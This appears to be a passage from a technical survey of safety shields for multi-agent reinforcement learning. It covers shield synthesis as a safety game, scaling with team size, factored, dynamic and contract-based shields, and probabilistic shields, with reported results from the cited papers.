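A shield sits between the agents and the environment and blocks any action after which the safety specification could no longer be guaranteed. With the shield in place, the agents can explore freely and change their policies at any time. An algorithm computes the shield before training from the specification and a model of the environment, so the shield doesn't depend on the policies or the reward. However, the algorithm has to consider the joint states of all agents that can endanger one another, and the number of these states grows quickly as agents are added.

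### Synthesizing a shield

The algorithm starts from the product system, in which every state includes the state of the rule's monitor. It requires the possible next states after each joint action, but not their probabilities. It treats the system as a safety game between the team and the environment. At each step, the team chooses a joint action, and the environment then chooses any of the possible next states. The team loses if the monitor ever enters "bad".

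The winning region is the set of states from which the team can keep the monitor out of "bad" forever. To find it, the algorithm starts with every state whose monitor is not in "bad". It then repeatedly removes states where every joint action might lead out of the set, until no such states remain. The repetition is necessary because removing one state can leave another without a safe action.

For example, suppose the signal has flashed and a moving robot rolls forward one more cell when it brakes. Robot 2 is on the bridge, where it may stall. If robot 1 is moving in the last cell before the bridge, neither robot has broken a rule yet, but robot 1 will be on the bridge at the next step whatever it does. The algorithm therefore removes this state from the winning region. If robot 1 is one cell farther back, it can still brake and stop in the last cell, so that state remains.

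In each winning state, the shield permits the joint actions whose possible next states are all winning. Here it lets robot 1 brake but not drive on. A team that uses only permitted actions never leaves the winning region, so it never breaks the rule. The shield is in effect a barrier function with two values, 0 in the winning region and 1 outside it, and it permits exactly the admissible actions.

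The algorithm finds the largest winning region, so if the starting state is outside it, no joint policy can guarantee the rule in this model.

### The size of the game

The following table shows how the game grows for robots on a grid of 36 cells, if each robot can stay or move in four directions:

| Robots | Joint positions | Joint actions | Combinations of position and action |
|---|---|---|---|
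| 1 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 25 | 32,400 |
| 4 | about 1.7 million | 625 | about 1 billion |
| 8 | about 2.8 trillion | 390,625 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

A three-state monitor can triple these position counts. At a billion combinations per second, one pass over the whole game would take about a second for four robots and about 35 years for eight. Synthesis tools can avoid some of this work by handling whole sets of states at once, but how much they avoid depends on the problem.

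A coarser model also reduces the number of states the shield must track. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) give the example of two agents in a corridor of six cells. To prevent collisions, the shield needs only the distance and direction from one agent to the other, which have 11 possible values, compared with 36 possible pairs of positions. The safety guarantee then holds only if the coarse model includes every movement that could cause a violation.

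### One shield for the team, or one for each area

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built two kinds of shield for LTL safety rules. Their central shield receives all agents' intended actions before any agent moves. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and it penalizes the agents whose actions it changed. For example, if both robots try to enter the empty bridge, the shield holds back only one.

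Factored shields divide the space into areas, each with its own shield. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join another. Unless both shields permit the move, the agent takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is. Each shield must also account for the possibility that a departing agent is blocked, so a robot following closely behind another must wait at the border until the first one has gone.

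The researchers tested both kinds on four grid maps. On each, two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The learning algorithm was CQ-learning, in which an agent takes the other into account only where it has detected conflicts. After 1,000 training episodes, the average results over ten runs were:

| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps, no shield | Steps, central shield | Steps, factored shields | Collisions, no shield |
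|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 0.3 |

(The collision counts appear to be totals over ten test episodes, because another algorithm had more collisions than steps.)

Both kinds of shield prevented every collision. The central shield also led to shorter routes on three of the four maps. On the MIT map, however, independent Q-learning without a shield had no collisions and needed only 20.8 steps, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered more there. The same algorithm had 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map.

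Every shield took less than two minutes to compute with 16 GB of memory, but central synthesis failed on these maps for more than two agents. Factored shields handled four agents in two navigation tasks, with each shield covering a 5 × 5 area. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded learner had 207 collisions in the first task and 14,419 in the second, while the shielded learner had none. The unshielded learner earned more reward in the second task.

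The computation a factored shield requires depends on how many agents can be in its area at once. With two agents and nine cells, each agent is either in one of the cells or outside the area, which gives 100 combinations regardless of the size of the whole map. With four agents, there are 10,000. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that the reduction in computation largely disappears unless very few agents interact. The method also needs a rule that can be split by area, unlike a limit on the number of moving robots in the entire warehouse. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues chose the areas by hand.

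### Splitting a central shield between agents

To act without communicating, each agent needs a mask, its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of actions from the masks must be safe. Adalat and colleagues show how restrictive this can be with an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. On the bridge, 1 would mean "enter" and 0 "wait".

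A central shield permits the joint actions (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). If each agent may choose only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither may choose 1, because the other might choose 1 as well. These independent masks leave only (0,0). If (1,0) earns the most reward, the team loses its best safe action. In the bridge example, neither robot ever crosses.

In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis proposed a less restrictive way to build masks. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the method computes a central shield and picks one safe joint action for each situation. It then adds actions to the agents' masks, as long as every combination remains safe and the agents can still work out the shield's next state from their own observations. Starting from (0,0), it could add 1 to agent 1's mask, which permits (0,0) and (1,0), but it could not then add 1 to agent 2's mask. Starting with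 agent 2 would keep (0,1) instead of (1,0). No pair of masks can keep both, because masks that permit (1,0) and (0,1) also permit the unsafe action (1,1).

The resulting shields need no communication. But the method starts from a central shield, so it does not help when central synthesis is too large to carry out.

### Shields that merge and split

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid the delays at the borders of factored shields. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close, their shields merge into one that covers their joint actions, and it splits again when they move apart. If all agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a central shield, so the computation is hardest when the agents are most likely to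 collide.

The algorithm computes these shields during the run and looks only k steps ahead to limit computation. Brorholt and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safety indefinitely. In the braking example with k = 1, the shield would let robot 1 drive into the last cell before the bridge, because this breaks no rule at that step. One step later, robot 1 would have no safe action left. With k = 2, the shield would detect the danger in time. In general, k must be at least the number of steps the agents need to get out of danger.

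Xiao and colleagues also train a neural network to predict the environment, so nobody has to supply a model. The algorithm collects the training data by taking random actions without a shield, and they claim safety only with high probability. Dynamic shields block fewer safe behaviours than factored ones, but they do not guarantee safety absolutely.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues replace the central shield with a separate shield for each agent, computed using only the variables that the agent observes. Each agent may rely only on the guarantees of agents that come before it in a fixed order. Agent 1 assumes nothing about the others, agent 2 assumes that agent 1 keeps its guarantee, and so on. This order prevents circular arguments in which two guarantees each hold only because the other does.

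The main example is a platoon of cars. Each controlled car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and must keep this gap above 0 and below 200 metres. Without assumptions about the other cars, most of the cars have no shield, because a car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a collision it can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield exists. The next car can then assume that it won't be hit from behind, and the same argument applies to each car in turn up to the front.

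Local shields make the synthesis problem much smaller. If speed takes 16 values and the gap 199, one car has about 51,000 possible observations, while three cars have about 162 million joint states and ten cars about 5 × 10³². For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, central synthesis was less than 3% complete when it was stopped after 12 hours. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, synthesis took 78 minutes for the central shield and 3 seconds for the local shields.

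Synthesizing one local shield for the full range of gaps took 6.5 seconds. Because every agent has the same task, this shield worked for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars, and it could work for a hundred without further synthesis. The researchers observed no violations in their tests.

The shields also made training easier. Because the shields keep each car from hitting the one ahead, a car's observations depend only on the cars in front of it, so the researchers could train the agents one at a time from front to back. The sum of the gaps over each run fell to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving. A single learner that controlled all the cars barely improved on random driving.

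Somebody has to supply the guarantees and their order, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art". Some problems have no suitable order. On a ring road, for example, every car has another one behind it, so no car can come first in the order.

The bridge does have an order. Robot 2 guarantees that it will enter only when robot 1 is neither on the bridge nor at its entrance. Robot 1 relies on this guarantee and enters only when the bridge is empty. The robots can therefore never meet on the bridge, but robot 2 has to wait even if robot 1 is just parked at the entrance. A central shield would let robot 2 cross in that case.

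### Promises that support one another

In the contracts of Adalat and colleagues, each agent promises to follow its own safety rule, and these rules together must imply the team's rule. The promises may depend on one another in a circle. In the two-agent example, agent 2 could promise always to choose 0. Agent 1 may then choose 0 or 1, which restores (1,0) and still excludes (1,1). This contract also excludes (0,1), so agents that should take turns need promises that depend on the state, for example on which agent holds the bridge's token.

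To certify a contract, the algorithm gives each promise its own monitor and combines the monitors with the team's joint state. It solves a safety game on this product. In each winning state, it chooses masks for which every combination of allowed actions leads to another winning state. The circular argument is sound because it proceeds by induction over time. On the ring road, if nobody has collided so far and every car follows its mask, nobody collides at the next step.

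The game still covers the joint state of the whole team, so certifying even one contract can take as much work as synthesizing a central shield. The algorithm also has to search for a suitable contract. With 64 candidate promises per agent, two agents have 4,096 combinations and four have almost 17 million. Contracts let agents do more without communication, but they don't reduce the computation that synthesis requires.

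Each agent must also be able to work out its mask from its own observations and the name of the current contract. Certification does not check this condition.

The algorithm builds a library of certified contracts before training. During training, it switches contracts between episodes and favours those that earn the team more reward. These switches cannot cause a violation because every contract in the library is safe. If one of the contracts permits an optimal safe policy, the shields do not reduce the best achievable reward, but training may not find that contract and policy.

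Five of the six test environments had two controlled agents each: trains on a single track, robots in a warehouse, agents routing paths on a grid, agents collecting food together, and a car platoon. The sixth, Pressure Plate, had three agents. Two stand on plates that hold doors open while the third runs to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back. Independent masks keep the runner out of the doorways, because the other two could step off their plates at any time. A contract commits the other two to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

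In Pressure Plate and two other environments, no shield made of independent masks existed for the chosen rule. Where one did exist, teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using it, and their reward approached that of a centrally controlled team with a central shield. The search covered 2 to 12,001 contracts per environment and certified 1 to 390.

Training with contracts took between half an hour and just over an hour per run, about as long as with ordinary shields. These times exclude building the library, and Adalat and colleagues do not report how long that took.

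The test problems were also small. The platoon had three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and a maximum gap of 20, whereas Brorholt and colleagues used ten cars, speeds from −10 to 20 and a maximum gap of 200. The results show that contracts can recover useful cooperation in small teams, but the experiments did not test whether the method works for large ones.

### Random and unknown motion

All these shields are designed to rule out every violation, however unlikely. Suppose a robot waiting at the bridge rolls onto it with probability 0.0001 per step, whatever action it takes. An ordinary shield then can't let the other robot cross while the first one waits there. A probabilistic shield instead keeps the total probability of a violation below a limit.

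A common version, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it is riskier than the safest one available by more than a set factor. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the δ-shield doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, because several permitted risks can together exceed the safety limit.

They also prove that no shield can always enforce a probability limit while leaving every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a robot reaches either the left or the right junction, each with probability 0.5. At each junction, one available action always breaks the rule, and the probability of breaking it must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action at only one junction is within the limit, but one that takes it at both breaks the rule every time. When the robot is at the left junction, the shield has no information about what it would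 have done at the right one. The designer therefore has to decide in advance at which junction to allow the bad action, just as only one of two independent masks can include 1.

Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that are safe and as permissive as possible once such choices are fixed. The construction uses records of past runs and may need many of them.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) handles unknown transition probabilities by using samples to calculate an interval for each one. It then computes a barrier function that must hold for at least one action in each state, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

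The shield tracks a violation budget whose expected next value may not exceed its current value. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and an action breaks the rule with probability at most 0.02. Since a violation counts as a budget of 1, the budget after a safe outcome can be at most (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.031.

If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the rule holds with at least the required probability. The experiments used 95% confidence intervals. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield existed. A shield based on single estimates instead of intervals often exceeded the allowed violation rate when samples were limited. These measured rates are rough because each measurement used only 15 test episodes.

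Both papers cover only one agent, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave games with several players to future work. Their experiments used up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. At that rate, the 36-cell grid would require 648 million samples for two robots and about 21 trillion for four. If each robot's motion depends only on its own position and action, samples can be collected for each robot separately, and 3.6 million per robot are enough.

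### How far the scaling objection holds

Central shields scale poorly as agents are added. The grid tests failed with more than two agents, and the three-car platoon would have taken weeks at its initial rate of progress. But the computation needed for a certificate covering the whole team grows in the same way, so comparing a central shield with a local certificate doesn't show that shields are the problem.

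The amount of computation local methods need depends mainly on how many agents can directly affect one another. This is true of factored shields, ordered guarantees, small-gain conditions and graph barrier functions. If that number stays small, synthesis need not take more computation as the team grows. The platoon is the best evidence for this, but it is an unusually easy case because its agents are identical and have an obvious order.

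Continuous motion is a more serious difficulty for shields. Synthesis needs a finite model, and if positions and speeds are divided into a grid, the number of cells grows as it does in grid checks of certificates. A neural barrier function such as the one in GCBF+ can take exact positions and speeds as input, but nobody has verified that network, while a synthesized shield comes with a proof for its finite model.

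### What shields offer that learned certificates lack

A shield works from the first training episode, even if the agents choose their actions at random. The Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues, by contrast, requires a safe initial policy, and Lagrangian methods may exceed their limits during training. The shield's guarantee also holds after every policy update, while a certificate for a trained policy has to be checked again.

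In an earlier example, a certificate proved that robots which sometimes misread the signal break a bridge rule with probability at most 1.1%. A shield with its own correct reading of the signal would block the early entries and stop robot 2 from driving onto an occupied bridge, so the probability of a violation would be zero.

If central synthesis finishes without finding a shield, no joint policy can guarantee the rule in the model, so the designer has to change the rule or the robots. A failed search for a certificate does not rule out such a policy, and neither does a failure of the local methods, which may only mean that nobody has found suitable promises.

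Like a barrier function, a shield usually permits the agents to wait forever. It also has to stay in place after training, because the policies may have learned to rely on its corrections and they have no safety guarantee without it.
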